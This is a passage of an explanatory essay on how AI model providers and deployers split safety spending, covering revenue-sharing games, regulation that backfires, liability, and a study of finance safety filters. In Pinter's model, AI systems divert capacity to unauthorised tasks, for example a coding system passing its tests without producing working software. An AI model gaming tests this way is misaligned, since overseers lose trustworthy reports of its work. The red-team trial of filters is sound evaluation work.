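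An employer can persuade a valued worker to stay, but an agency with a few thousand chats a month has no influence on when a provider retires a model, because the provider decides for all of its thousands of customers at once. The new version may also be worse at the agency's particular task, even if it is better on average.

Finally, unlike a worker, a model doesn't take its skill to another job and can't refuse to be retrained, and the provider decides when it changes. For the firm, this is like having an employee replaced every year or so, usually by a more capable one who has to learn the firm's ways from the beginning. A better successor can make an old adaptation partly or wholly unnecessary before the provider withdraws the old model. If a new model saves $6,000 of the agency's $10,000 a month with no adaptation, the original work is worth only $4,000 a month from then on.

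A deployer may not notice that its model has been replaced. When Google retired Gemini 3.7 Flash on October 8, 2026, it automatically sent requests for that model to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A deployer's software would have kept running, but on a model the deployer might never have tested.

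## How a provider and one deployer divide safety work

The theory of job training gives a fairly clear answer about who pays when work is plainly general or specific. But either company could do much of the work that makes a chatbot safer. To stop the travel agency's chatbot from promising refunds the agency doesn't owe, the provider could train its model to be more careful about promises, or the agency could add instructions and filters. Both companies gain if the mistakes stop, and each would prefer the other to pay.

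### Revenue shares first, then investment

*Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) treats this as a game with three moves. First, the provider and the deployer agree how to divide the revenue from the finished product. The provider gets a share δ, between 0 and 1, and the deployer gets the rest. Next, the provider invests in the model and brings its performance to some level. The deployer then sees the result and decides whether to use the model and, if so, how much further to improve it. Each company pays for its own improvements.

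In the paper's illustration, the companies agree to give the provider 80 per cent of the revenue. The provider brings performance to 21 and the deployer raises it to 25. If the product earns 25, the provider collects 20 and the deployer 5, before costs.

Laufer and colleagues solve the game by working backward from the last move, when the deployer compares the cost of a further improvement with its own share of the extra revenue. The provider can predict that choice and takes it into account when deciding how much to invest. Both companies can foresee these decisions while they bargain over δ.

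A company with all the bargaining power may still want to leave the other a share of the revenue. Suppose the deployer can make any improvement for half what it would cost the provider. In the quadratic version of the game, where the cost of an improvement rises with the square of its size, a provider that could dictate terms would take two thirds of the revenue. If it took everything, the deployer would have no reason to improve the product, and the provider would earn 0.25. By taking two thirds, it would earn 0.33, because the deployer's work would raise final performance from 0.5 to 0.67. Laufer and colleagues compare this to Apple, which lets outside developers write iPhone apps and shares the revenue with them.

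Providers usually charge by the token, so the revenue share δ is a simplification. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, interpret it as the outcome of licensing and subscription deals. If a safer chatbot attracts more customers and the provider sells more tokens as a result, the provider collects part of the gain. Under a flat fee, it collects none once the deployer has signed. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) replaces the revenue share with two prices set by the provider, one for running the model and one for fine-tuning it. Deployers then decide how much data to fine-tune on.

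### Contributors, free-riders and abstainers

*Fine-Tuning Games* sorts deployers into three types. A contributor improves the model before selling the product, a free-rider sells it without improving the model, and an abstainer doesn't use it. In most cases two facts about the unimproved model are enough to tell which type a deployer will be. One is whether the deployer's share of revenue would cover its fixed costs. The other is whether a small improvement would add more to that share than it costs. If r is revenue, φ is the deployer's cost, α₀ is the performance the provider has reached and a prime marks the effect of a small further improvement, the two conditions are

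(1 − δ)r(α₀) > φ(α₀) and (1 − δ)r′(α₀) > φ′(α₀)

Suppose the unimproved model would earn 100 at the travel agency, the companies split revenue equally, and connecting the model to the booking system costs the agency 30, which its share of 50 covers. If a round of testing costs 10 and adds 30 to revenue, the agency receives 15, so it contributes. If the round adds only 16, the agency would receive 8, so it free-rides, even though the two companies together would gain more than the 10 the round costs. A deployer also counts as free-riding if it contributes nothing because its model is already good enough for the job, even though it isn't shirking.

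If connecting the model costs 70 and testing would also lose money, the agency abstains. An agency that would lose money on the unimproved model can still contribute if it gains enough from testing to cover the loss. With a connection cost of 60, the agency starts 10 behind. If three rounds of testing each gain it 5, it ends up 5 ahead and contributes. If only one round gains it 5, it is still 5 behind and abstains.

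A survey that found little testing among deployers would therefore need careful interpretation, because some of those deployers might have nothing worth fixing, while others would be skipping work that their provider would have liked them to do.

### Why sharing revenue leaves safety too low

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, apply the same game to safety. In their simplest version the product has a single attribute, a safety score that starts at zero and has no natural unit, so 0.5 does not mean "half safe". The provider raises the score to β₀ and the deployer raises it to β₁. Each unit of final safety brings in revenue r, and the costs are quadratic, with c₀ and c₁ setting how expensive safety is for each company:

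Provider's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Deployer's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

A little more safety earns the provider δr per unit and costs it 2c₀β₀ per unit, so the provider stops adding safety when the two are equal, at β₀ = δr/2c₀. By the same reasoning, the deployer adds (1 − δ)r/2c₁. When r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1, the provider supplies δ/2 and the deployer (1 − δ)/2. In this case, the revenue split changes how much safety each company supplies, but the total is always 0.5.

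With equal shares, each company adds 0.25 at a cost of 0.0625, receives 0.25 in revenue and makes a profit of 0.1875. A single owner of both companies would count the whole return on each improvement, so it would have each company add 0.5, for a safety level of 1. Revenue would be 1 and total costs 0.5, leaving a profit of 0.5, compared with the 0.375 that the separate companies earn between them. Even without considering customers, the separate companies provide only half the safety that would be best for them jointly (the joint-profit benchmark), because each pays the full cost of its own effort but keeps only part of the return.

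Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed this problem for groups of people who produce something together, and Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, fills in the proof. For effort to be efficient, each member has to gain a full dollar when their effort brings in one more dollar. If the members divide all the revenue among themselves, their gains from that dollar can add up to only one dollar. No rule for dividing all the revenue can therefore produce efficient effort when the members act without seeing one another's effort. Efficient effort requires a rule that sometimes throws money away, such as one that pays everybody a bonus if output reaches the efficient level and pays nobody otherwise.

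But a deployer sees the provider's model before it starts work. Strausz, in *Moral Hazard in Sequential Teams*, shows that when members act in turn and observe what came before, some rules divide all the revenue and still produce efficient effort. In the example above, the companies could agree that the deployer will receive 0.25 if final safety reaches 1, and that the provider will keep all the revenue if it doesn't. The deployer will finish the job only if the provider has already reached 0.5, since otherwise finishing would cost more than 0.25. The provider earns 0.5 after costs if it reaches exactly 0.5 and at most 0.25 if it stops short, and going further would only add to its costs. A fixed payment of 0.25 from the provider to the deployer, agreed beforehand, then leaves each with 0.25.

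So the shortfall comes from paying each side a constant percentage. Better contracts could in principle remove it, but they would need a measure of final safety that both companies accept and a court can check. Bhattacharyya and Lafontaine (1995), in *Double-Sided Moral Hazard and the Nature of Share Contracts*, observe that revenue-sharing contracts in practice tend to be simple, often linear, and rarely adjusted to the particular partner. They find that a model in which both sides' effort matters can account for much of this. A constant share is therefore a reasonable description of how companies behave, even though better contracts are possible in principle.

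### How a weak rule can lower safety

Suppose a regulator sees safety at 0.5 and requires the deployer's finished product to score at least 0.49, but requires nothing of the provider. The product already exceeds this minimum, but the rule changes what would happen if the provider did less safety work.

Without the rule, if the provider spent nothing, the deployer would still add only its usual 0.25. Safety would be 0.25, and the provider would earn 0.125, less than the 0.1875 it earns by investing. With the rule, the deployer has to bring safety up to 0.49 whatever the provider has done. The provider can cut its spending from 0.0625 to zero and lose only 0.005 in revenue, so its profit rises to 0.245. The deployer's cost rises from 0.0625 to 0.2401, just under the 0.245 it receives, so it stays in business with a profit of 0.0049. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

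Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring. They prove that in the one-attribute game with quadratic costs, some floor on the deployer alone backfires whenever both companies receive some of the revenue. With equal shares and the same costs as before, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 lowers it by almost a quarter. The range widens as the provider's share grows, starting at 0.45 if the provider receives 20 per cent of revenue and at about 0.30 if it receives 80 per cent. A floor at or above 0.5 can't backfire, because a deployer that complies must reach at least the old level of safety.

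These figures assume an even split, but in the game the companies bargain after the regulator has announced its rule. In the paper's proof, they choose the split that gives the largest combined profit. The provider's share then rises to 87.75 per cent, and it spends 0.060, almost as much as before. The deployer also spends 0.060 and makes no profit. If the companies instead choose the split that maximizes the product of their profits, a standard solution called Nash bargaining, the provider spends nothing but receives only 25.5 per cent. Each company then earns about 0.125, a third less than without the rule. Safety is 0.49 in all these cases. How the companies bargain therefore determines which of them suffers from the rule and whether the provider invests at all.

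In Fast Company Middle East, Laufer gives the example of a company that builds an application for clinical notes. A rule on that company alone makes it do more safety work, but the developer of the underlying model may do less, so patients may be no safer.

Adding a minimal duty for the provider doesn't solve the problem. A revised abstract of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* extends the warning to rules that fall "predominantly" on deployers, and the arithmetic supports this. With the deployer's floor at 0.49, the provider still gains by cutting back on safety work unless its own floor is at least about 0.24, which is nearly the level it would have chosen voluntarily.

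### Rules that bind both companies

Stronger floors on both companies can leave everyone in the game better off. Suppose the regulator requires the provider's model to reach 0.5 and the final product to reach 1. Each company then adds 0.5 at a cost of 0.25 and receives 0.5 in revenue, so its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The table compares this with other rules when the companies share revenue equally and r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1.

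| Rule | Final safety | Provider's cost | Deployer's cost | Provider's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.2401 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Deployer must reach 1 | 1 | 0.086 | 0.5 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 and deployer 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

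The companies could not reach the last row just by promising each other to invest more. Once the provider has reached 0.5, the deployer earns 0.3125 by adding its usual 0.25, but only 0.25 by adding the 0.5 it promised. Adding the usual amount would leave the provider with 0.125, less than it earns with no agreement. A provider that foresees this won't make the extra investment. Laufer and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma and call regulation a commitment device, since it lets each company rely on the other. Together the companies would pay up to 0.125 for such a rule.

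They suggest that this may explain why some companies ask for regulation. The table also supports a less flattering explanation. A provider earns more under a strict rule that applies only to deployers than under any other rule shown, because the deployer must do most of the work and the provider helps only enough to stop it from quitting. The provider's preferred floor for the deployer is 1.125, higher than the level that is best for the two together. Readers can therefore infer little about a provider's motives from its call for regulation unless they know which companies it wants to regulate.

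The floors of 0.5 and 1 also benefit both companies only if the split is fairly even. The provider loses if its share is below about 41 per cent, and the deployer loses if the provider's share is above about 59 per cent. For other splits, Laufer and colleagues prove a weaker result, that both companies benefit from floors slightly above what each already does if the final product's floor rises twice as much as the provider's.

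They also simulated 49,686 versions of a game in which the companies choose performance as well as safety. Safety floors again backfired when they were just below the unregulated safety level of 0.5 and fell mainly on the deployer. The rules that raised both companies' profits placed roughly equal demands on each, and combined profit was highest with floors of 0.5 and 1. In a separate example with one provider and three deployers, a floor of 1.2 on the deployers alone reduced safety in two of the three domains. All this evidence comes from proofs and simulations, and nobody has yet shown a provider cutting its safety spending in response to an actual rule on deployers.

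### Whether the results survive weaker assumptions

Laufer and colleagues assume that the companies know each other's costs. Under the 0.49 floor, this knowledge is valuable to the provider because the deployer's profit is tiny. If the deployer's costs were 5 per cent higher than the provider believed, the deployer would refuse to sell the product and the provider would earn nothing. A cautious provider can guard against this by spending only 0.0015, which is enough to keep a deployer whose costs are 20 per cent higher than expected. If the costs turn out to be as expected, safety still falls to 0.49.

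Not knowing the companies' costs is a bigger problem for the regulator. If safety costs the deployer 20 per cent more than in the main example, unregulated safety is only 0.458, and the same floor of 0.49 improves it. The regulator has to know how safe the product would be without any rule to tell a useful floor from a harmful one. A floor set slightly below ordinary good practice is the most likely to backfire.

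Because the cost curves are quadratic, sharing the work lowers its total cost. Raising safety from 0 to 1 costs 1 if one company does it all, but only 0.5 if two companies each do half. The curves also make the first small improvement almost free, so an unregulated deployer with any share of the revenue will contribute something, rather than free-riding as in the 2023 paper. Real testing has set-up costs, though, such as the staff time to write the first example answers. Laufer and colleagues expect their proof to work for steeper cost curves too. However, Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no backfiring in a model with a different cost curve, competing deployers and explicit bargaining over fees.

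The assumption that either company's work can replace the other's is more doubtful. Under this assumption, a unit of safety counts the same whoever adds it, so the deployer can make up for everything the provider leaves out. In practice, a travel agency can correct out-of-date refund terms but may be unable to fix a fault when the repair requires access to the model's weights. If the deployer can add no more than 0.3, the provider has to add 0.19 to meet the 0.49 floor and keep the product on sale, so it cuts its spending from 0.0625 to 0.0361 and no further. If the deployer can't add more than the 0.25 it already does, the provider gains nothing by cutting back and safety stays at 0.5. Backfiring is therefore most plausible for faults that a deployer can catch with filters and instructions, at some expense, and least plausible for those that only the provider can repair.

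The provider may also control how much the deployer can do. In the game that Qiu and colleagues study, the provider chooses how open the model is, and halving the openness doubles the deployer's cost of any given improvement. A provider that wants the deployer to take over safety work therefore has to give it the access it needs.

Backfiring also requires that customers pay more for a safer product. If revenue didn't depend on safety, neither company would spend anything on it voluntarily, so the provider would have no spending to cut and any floor the companies could afford would raise safety. The danger is thus greatest in markets that already reward safety to some extent, where a rule can displace voluntary work. Customers may also care about performance. When improving both safety and performance is very expensive in the simulations, the companies specialize. A rule on the provider alone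 leads it to work on safety while the deployer works on performance, and a rule on the deployer alone reverses the roles.

Both the harmful and the helpful results assume that companies obey the rule or leave the market. In Qiu and colleagues' game about openness rules, a provider can instead fall short of the standard and pay a penalty. If a deployer has the same option here, the helpful result needs stronger enforcement. Suppose a deployer that ignores the 0.49 floor faces an expected fine of 0.01, allowing for the chance that it isn't caught. The provider must now do more of the work to make compliance worthwhile for the deployer, but it can still cut its spending from 0.0625 to 0.0196, and safety still ends at 0.49.

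By contrast, a fine of 0.01 would not sustain the floors of 0.5 and 1. The deployer gains 0.0625 by stopping at 0.75, so the expected fine must be at least that large. Deterring the provider takes a larger fine. If the deployer is sure to comply, the provider can drop to 0.293, the lowest level at which the deployer won't quit, and earn 0.414 instead of 0.25, so the expected fine must exceed 0.164. Weak enforcement can therefore eliminate a strong rule's benefits and still leave most of the harm that a weak rule causes.

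The game also leaves out third-party harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many possible harms from AI fall on third parties. Suppose each unit of safety also prevents losses of 0.5 to third parties. The best level of safety for everyone is then 1.5, while the best for the two companies together is 1 and the level they reach with no rule is 0.5. Floors of 0.75 for the provider and 1.5 for the final product would achieve the best level for everyone. Each company would spend 0.5625, receive 0.75 and make a profit of 0.1875, the same profit it makes with no rule.

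## How competition and spillovers change what deployers spend

A travel agency usually competes with other agencies that use the same model, so what it spends on safety affects them too. A safer chatbot can take customers from rivals, which gives the agency an extra reason to spend. But if rivals can copy its lessons for free, each agency would rather wait for another to spend first. Whether competing deployers spend too much or too little depends largely on which of these effects is stronger.

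### One provider and many rival deployers

Tsoy studies a provider that serves several competing deployers, also using travel agencies as the example. The provider first buys safety data, such as human corrections or examples of attacks, and trains its model on it. It then bargains with each agency over the price of access. Each agency decides how much of its own safety data to add, and finally the agencies compete for customers. The provider's data makes every agency's chatbot safer, while an agency's own data helps only that agency.

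When a chatbot makes a mistake, the agency loses money through fines or a damaged reputation. The provider loses nothing directly, but it can charge more for a model that makes fewer mistakes. If the provider has n units of data and the agency adds k, errors cost the agency b/(k + n^ρ)^β per sale. A higher β means errors fall faster as data accumulates. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because general data suits an agency's work less well than its own data.

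Each agency then follows a simple rule:

k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ), where k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here λ is the price the agency pays for a unit of data, and A measures how much its profit falls when its cost per sale rises. At the target k_m, one more unit of data saves the agency exactly what it costs. Each agency tops up the provider's work to that target. If the provider does more, the agencies do correspondingly less, which saves them money but prevents no additional errors unless the provider's work alone exceeds the target.

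Suppose 16 agencies use the model, a unit of data costs 1 for everyone, bA is 100, β is 1 and ρ is ½. The target is then √100, or 10. The provider charges each agency a fixed subscription on top of the cost of running the model. It has half the bargaining power, so it collects half of what it saves each agency. With n units of data it saves each agency √n, so it collects 8√n in total and maximizes 8√n − n by choosing n = 16. The industry gains 16√n − n, which is highest at n = 64.

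With 16 units, the provider covers 4 of the 10 that each agency wants, and each agency adds 6. With 64 units, it would cover 8, and each agency would add 2. The chatbots are equally safe either way. One of the provider's units is free because it represents the safety the model has before any extra training, so total spending is 15 + 96 = 111 in the market, compared with 63 + 32 = 95 if the provider bought 64. The difference of 16 is duplicated work, since each agency pays separately for improvements that the provider could have bought once for all.

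The agencies could in principle pay the provider to do more. Moving from 16 units to 64 would cost the provider 48 and save the agencies 64. The provider would recover only 32 through higher fees, so it would lose 16, while the agencies would gain 32. If each agency contributed 1.50 in advance, everyone would be better off. But no agency would cover the provider's loss alone, since each gains only 2, and each would prefer the others to pay. The provider also faces a hold-up problem, because it has already bought the data when it bargains over fees.

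The provider's incentive to buy extra data grows with its number of customers. If the target stayed at 10, a provider with four agencies would buy no extra data, while one with 40 would buy 100 units and leave the agencies nothing to add. This fits the earlier conclusion from training theory that the provider should pay for work useful to many deployers.

### Why competing deployers can spend too much

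The figure of 64 is best for the industry only if the agencies keep aiming for 10. That target is too high for the industry's profits, because much of what an agency gains from a safer chatbot comes from its rivals. Tsoy measures how similar the agencies' products are with a number γ, which is near 0 for unrelated products and near 1 for almost identical ones. With 16 agencies and γ at 0.5, every dollar of profit one agency gains by reducing its errors costs its rivals about 83 cents. When all the agencies improve, the industry keeps only 17 cents of each dollar they expected to gain.

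The table applies Tsoy's formulas to this example. Safety is measured in units of an agency's own data, and the provider's figure includes the free unit.

| Outcome | Provider's data | Data added per agency | Safety | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 16 | 6 | 10 | 111 |
| Provider does what is best for the industry, agencies still aim for 10 | 64 | 2 | 10 | 95 |
| Best for profits and customers' gains as buyers | 64 | 1.4 | 9.4 | 85 |
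| Best for profits alone | 26 | 0 | 5.1 | 25 |

By the joint-profit benchmark, the agencies spend far too much and the provider too little. If the companies coordinated fully, the agencies would buy no data and the chatbots would be about half as safe. Customers would lose because higher error costs lead to higher prices. If customers' gains as buyers are also counted, the best target is 9.4 and the agencies overspend only slightly. By this measure, 16 agencies overspend only if γ is above one third, and two agencies never overspend.

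Competition does not necessarily raise spending, because it also reduces each agency's sales, and an agency that sells less has less to gain from making fewer errors. With the same costs and market size, an agency whose product had no close substitutes would aim for a safety level of about 19.

Tsoy's main measure of welfare includes what customers gain from buying but leaves out the harm that errors do to them. Including that harm can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that for every dollar avoidable errors cost an agency, its customers lose an additional amount that nobody compensates. If that amount exceeds about 16 cents, an agency that aims for 10 is spending too little. If it is a full dollar, the best target is 12.9.

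Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix and points out an opposite effect. Safer chatbots are cheaper to operate, so agencies use them more. If some errors harm customers no matter how much data the companies buy, more use causes more of that harm. The best level of safety spending could then be lower than if customers suffered no harm. This seems a poor reason to leave a preventable fault in place, and a rule limiting the chatbot's use would address the problem more directly.

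### How fees, rules and subsidies shift the work

Charging by the token makes the duplication worse. A token fee raises an agency's cost per sale, so the agency pays the fee and also loses customers to its rivals. In the example, every dollar the provider collects this way costs the agency about $1.26. The provider therefore captures only about 40 per cent of what it saves the agencies, instead of half, and buys 10 units of data instead of 16.

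Public policy can also change who does the work. The table shows what several measures would do under subscription fees, with token fees for comparison. Total cost includes any part the government pays.

| Change | Provider's data | Data added per agency | Safety | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 6 | 10 | 111 |
| Token fees | 10 | 6.8 | 10 | 118 |
| Agencies must reach 12 | 16 | 8 | 12 | 143 |
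| Provider must hold 64 units | 64 | 2 | 10 | 95 |
| Fines double the cost of errors | 16 | 10.1 | 14.1 | 177 |
| Government pays half of agencies' data costs | 4 | 12.1 | 14.1 | 197 |
| Government pays half of provider's data costs | 64 | 2 | 10 | 95 |

A minimum standard for the agencies has no effect unless it is above 10. When it is 12, the agencies buy all the extra data, and their combined profit falls by about 25. The provider's profit also falls, by about 3, because agencies with higher costs can bargain for lower fees.

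A standard for the provider has the opposite effect. Up to 100 units, it makes no chatbot safer because the agencies cut their own work to match. It still saves 16 in duplicated spending, so an audit of safety outcomes would understate its value.

Both subsidies cover half the cost of data, but their results differ. When the government subsidizes the agencies, they raise their target to 14.1, but the provider cuts its own data from 16 units to 4 because that data now saves the agencies less money. Subsidizing the provider leaves safety at 10 and eliminates the duplication. A subsidy of one half is exactly right here because the provider collects half the benefit of its work. Tsoy suggests that taxes on the companies could finance part of such a subsidy, since they gain from it together.

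These results assume perfect enforcement and similar deployers, and they concern ordinary errors, not catastrophes. They also assume the companies stay in the market, but a strict enough rule could lead agencies to stop using AI or make the provider's business unprofitable.

More competition among providers would let agencies bargain for lower fees, but in Tsoy's analysis the amounts of safety data stay the same as long as switching is costly. If all 16 agencies instead used an open-weight model that nobody improves for everyone, they would start with only the free unit of safety, and each would have to add 9 units. Safety would still be 10, but the total cost would rise from 111 to 144.

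### Why a rule on deployers does not backfire here

A weak safety rule on deployers can backfire in the game that Laufer and colleagues study. The deployer there makes up for a provider's cutback only when a rule forces it to, so the rule gives the provider a new opportunity to cut back. Such a rule does not backfire in Tsoy's model, because agencies already fill any gap below their target and the provider could leave the work to them without a rule.

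The timing of fee bargaining also matters. Laufer and colleagues fix the provider's percentage in advance, so it does not fall when the provider leaves more work to the deployer. In Tsoy's model, the provider and deployer settle fees after the provider has invested. A provider that leaves the deployer an extra unit of work has to accept a lower fee, and so bears part of the cost. Backfiring is therefore more likely when a provider and deployer agree terms for several years than when they renegotiate after each new model.

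### How liability passes into fees

A legislature might try to get the provider to do more by making it liable for some of the harm. Suppose an agency expects to pay $300 a month in compensation for its chatbot's errors, and a new law makes the provider pay $100 of that. The provider can raise the agency's fee by $100. The agency then pays $200 in compensation and $100 more for the model, so neither company is financially better or worse off than before.

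Tsoy proves a version of this for token fees. If a regulator merely divides existing liability between the provider and the deployers, the fees rise but safety spending and profits do not change. A law that creates new liability, by contrast, encourages more spending on safety when the companies can prevent most of the errors. When they cannot, it mainly makes the product less profitable, so they may spend less on safety.

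The first result depends on Tsoy's assumption that a liable provider can also bargain over how much safety data the agency will buy. Suppose instead that the contract covers only the fee, and the law moves half the cost of errors to the provider. The agency then counts only its own half when it decides how much data to buy, so its target falls from 10 to about 7. Shifting liability is neutral only if the contract also sets how much work the deployer will do and the provider can check that it was done.

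Posted prices weaken the result further. A provider with thousands of customers may raise its price for all of them by the average cost of their errors. A careful agency then pays the same increase as a careless one and has less to gain from being careful. To avoid this, the provider would have to charge each deployer according to its record, as a motor insurer does.

### Checking as a public good

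In Tsoy's model, an agency's safety work never helps its rivals. By contrast, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that a deployer that checks its AI also produces tools, precedents and knowledge about failures that other deployers can use. Checking is then a public good, so each deployer has a reason to free-ride on the rest.

In their model, many small deployers each choose an amount of checking v. The condition for a deployer's choice is

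κ′(v) = ϑ(1 − τ)L · ∂s/∂V

The left-hand side is the cost of a little more checking. On the right, L is the amount of work companies give to AI, τ measures how well the AI's behaviour matches what people want, and s is the share of its work that people can afford to check. V is the total checking everyone does, and ∂s/∂V is how much s rises when V rises slightly. The right-hand side is therefore the value of the harm that the extra checking prevents, multiplied by ϑ, the fraction of that value the deployer takes into account.

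When ϑ is 1, deployers do as much checking as is best for society, and when it is lower they do too little. If the cost of checking rises with the square of the amount done and each unit does equal good, a deployer with ϑ at 0.3 does 30 per cent of the socially best amount. Catalini and colleagues expect ϑ to be close to zero where liability is weak or harms are diffuse and delayed. They propose strict liability and compulsory insurance to raise it.

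Liability by itself is unlikely to raise ϑ to 1, though. Suppose a test costs 10 and would reveal that the model promises refunds whenever a customer mentions a death in the family. Each of 16 agencies loses 2 from this fault, including full compensation to its customers. The test is worth 32 to the agencies together but only 2 to the one that runs it, so none of them runs it. Each agency already pays for all the harm it causes, but ordinary liability doesn't reward it for sparing the other fifteen the same harm.

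A more serious fault can instead lead to duplicate testing. If the fault costs each agency 12, a test costs 10, and the agencies keep their findings secret, all 16 will run the test. Together they will spend 160, when one shared test would have been enough. If findings leak quickly, each agency may wait for another to test first, and the fault may remain for months. Catalini and colleagues observe that companies have reason to treat records of rare failures as a competitive asset, so one company repeats errors that another has already discovered. Pooled testing would avoid both problems if the agencies could agree on how to pay for it.

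Competition can also reduce spending if customers can't tell which deployers test carefully. In Tsoy's model, an agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs because it suffers fewer fines and less damage to its reputation. But a careful agency that customers can't recognize has higher costs than a careless one and no better reputation. Catalini and colleagues warn that careless deployers would then drive out careful ones, as sellers of bad used cars can drive out sellers of good ones when buyers can't tell the difference.

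They describe another spillover that resembles the original problem of job training. People learn to recognise a bad answer partly by doing routine work themselves, so a company that gives this work to AI trains fewer people to do so. In the simplest version of the model, the cost of checking a task is inversely proportional to the stock of human experience, so halving that stock doubles the cost. A company that keeps junior staff pays to train them, while any later employer may benefit from their judgement. Becker would answer that juniors can pay for the experience by accepting lower wages. That may not be enough if an AI system does the routine work so cheaply that the wage would have to fall below what a junior can live on.

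The case for underinvestment here rests on assumptions, not measurement. Catalini and colleagues give the public-good result in a footnote and leave its full formal treatment to a later version of the paper. They also do not estimate how much one deployer's checking helps another, although the size of the shortfall depends on it.

### When more checking is not better

Free-riding does not necessarily lead companies to check too little, as Pinter (2026) shows in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*. In his model, many small firms own AI systems that divert some of their computing capacity from useful work to an unauthorised task. For example, a coding system may pass its tests without producing software that does what the firm needs. An owner can pay for checks, such as hidden tests, that make diversion less rewarding for the system. The model has no separate provider, so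 the owner pays the full cost.

A firm that checks its AI more gets more useful work from it and hires more people to work alongside it. If every firm does this, they compete for the same workers and wages rise. Useful work then becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the improvement in the AI's behaviour. Each owner ignores this effect because one small firm cannot change wages. If nothing else linked the firms, they would check slightly too much, and a small coordinated cut in checking would leave people better off.

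But diverted capacity also raises the risk of a common loss that reduces everyone's income, for instance from an attack that spreads across shared systems. Each owner bears a share of any such loss but is too small to affect its likelihood, so it undervalues checking. Firms check too little if this effect outweighs the effect on wages, and too much if the wage effect is larger.

In Pinter's numerical example, the AI systems divert 37 per cent of capacity and there is roughly a 4 per cent chance of a loss that halves incomes. His formulas imply that each owner overestimates by about 6 per cent how much a little more checking will reduce diversion, because the owner ignores the rise in wages. The benefit of a lower common risk is about four times as large as the harm from this mistake, so the owners in the example check too little. If the risk were only about a quarter as sensitive to diversion,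 the two effects would roughly cancel.

The result is clearer for a policy that moves a little of firms' spending from buying AI capacity to checking the capacity they have. Welfare rises whenever the common risk depends on diversion, provided that this risk does not feed back too strongly on the AI systems' behaviour. Useful output does not fall, less capacity is diverted to the unauthorised task, and a common loss becomes less likely. How a deployer divides its AI budget between using AI and checking it may therefore matter more than the size of the budget.

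Nobody has measured the size of the common risk. Pinter asked four language models for plausible figures for a hypothetical group of software firms. The models' central answers implied a 0.1 to 1.3 per cent chance of a common loss in a year. These figures are AI-generated guesses, so they are weak grounds for deciding how much checking is enough.

### The assumptions that separate the three results

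The papers disagree mainly about how one deployer's work affects other companies. In Tsoy's model, it takes business from rivals without teaching them anything, so deployers can spend too much. Catalini and colleagues assume it helps everyone, so deployers spend too little. In Pinter's model, firms protect one another from a common loss but also bid up the wages they all pay, so they can spend too much or too little.

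The result for the 16 agencies is sensitive to whether part of each agency's data also makes its rivals' chatbots safer. If it does, each agency has less reason to buy data, because some of the benefit goes to its competitors. When a unit of one agency's data is worth a quarter of a unit to each rival, the agencies buy the amount that maximizes the industry's profits. Above a quarter, they buy too little. If customers' gains as buyers are also counted, the agencies start to buy too little at only about 1 per cent of a unit.

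The share that is useful to rivals depends on the kind of work. Examples of the agency's own fare codes are almost useless to anyone else, so Tsoy's original assumption fits them well. A test that exposes a fault in the general model may be as useful to every other deployer as to the one that ran it. The same agency could therefore spend too much on its fare codes and too little on finding faults in the model.

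Agencies also have reason to keep their findings private, so 16 of them could have large testing budgets but no shared list of the model's faults. Their total spending would suggest that they take safety seriously, but not how often they had paid to find the same error.

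## What testing, grounding and adaptation do for safety in a particular use

The economic models assume that spending on a deployed system makes it safer. For example, in Tsoy's model, errors fall smoothly as an agency adds data. In experiments, the safety gains are less regular and depend on the kind of work and sometimes on how the deployer combines the parts. Most of these experiments count wrong or unsafe answers rather than patients harmed or money lost.

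### Faults that general tests miss

Evaluation makes a chatbot safer only when the deployer uses the results to repair faults or to hold back a system that isn't ready to launch. Its value therefore depends on whether it finds faults that more general tests would miss.

General-purpose safety filters can miss most of what a financial firm needs to stop. A bank may put a filter in front of its chatbot, usually a smaller model that reads each message and flags the dangerous ones. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (2025) describes a trial of four general filters, including Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma, on 10,400 messages from exercises in which people tried to make financial question-answering systems misbehave. Annotators judged 5,898 of the messages unsafe under rules written for finance, on matters such as confidential information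 and market abuse. With default settings, the filters caught between 7 and 22 per cent of the unsafe messages. All four missed most requests for investment advice, such as "Should I buy SPY today?" (SPY is a stock-market fund).

The filters had scored much better on their developers' own tests. Llama Guard 3 had scored 0.94 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. On the financial messages it scored 0.34, even for subjects it is supposed to cover, such as violence and crime. Rewriting the filters' instructions to describe the financial rules helped little. With the new instructions, ShieldGemma caught 35 per cent of unsafe messages, up from 10 per cent, but it also flagged a third of 649 ordinary business questions.

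The people in these exercises were trying to cause problems, so the figures don't show how often an ordinary customer would get past a filter. Newer filters may also do better. Still, a bank could not have found this weakness in the published scores. Finding it took roughly 50,000 judgements, with two or more people labelling each of the 17,740 messages and replies.

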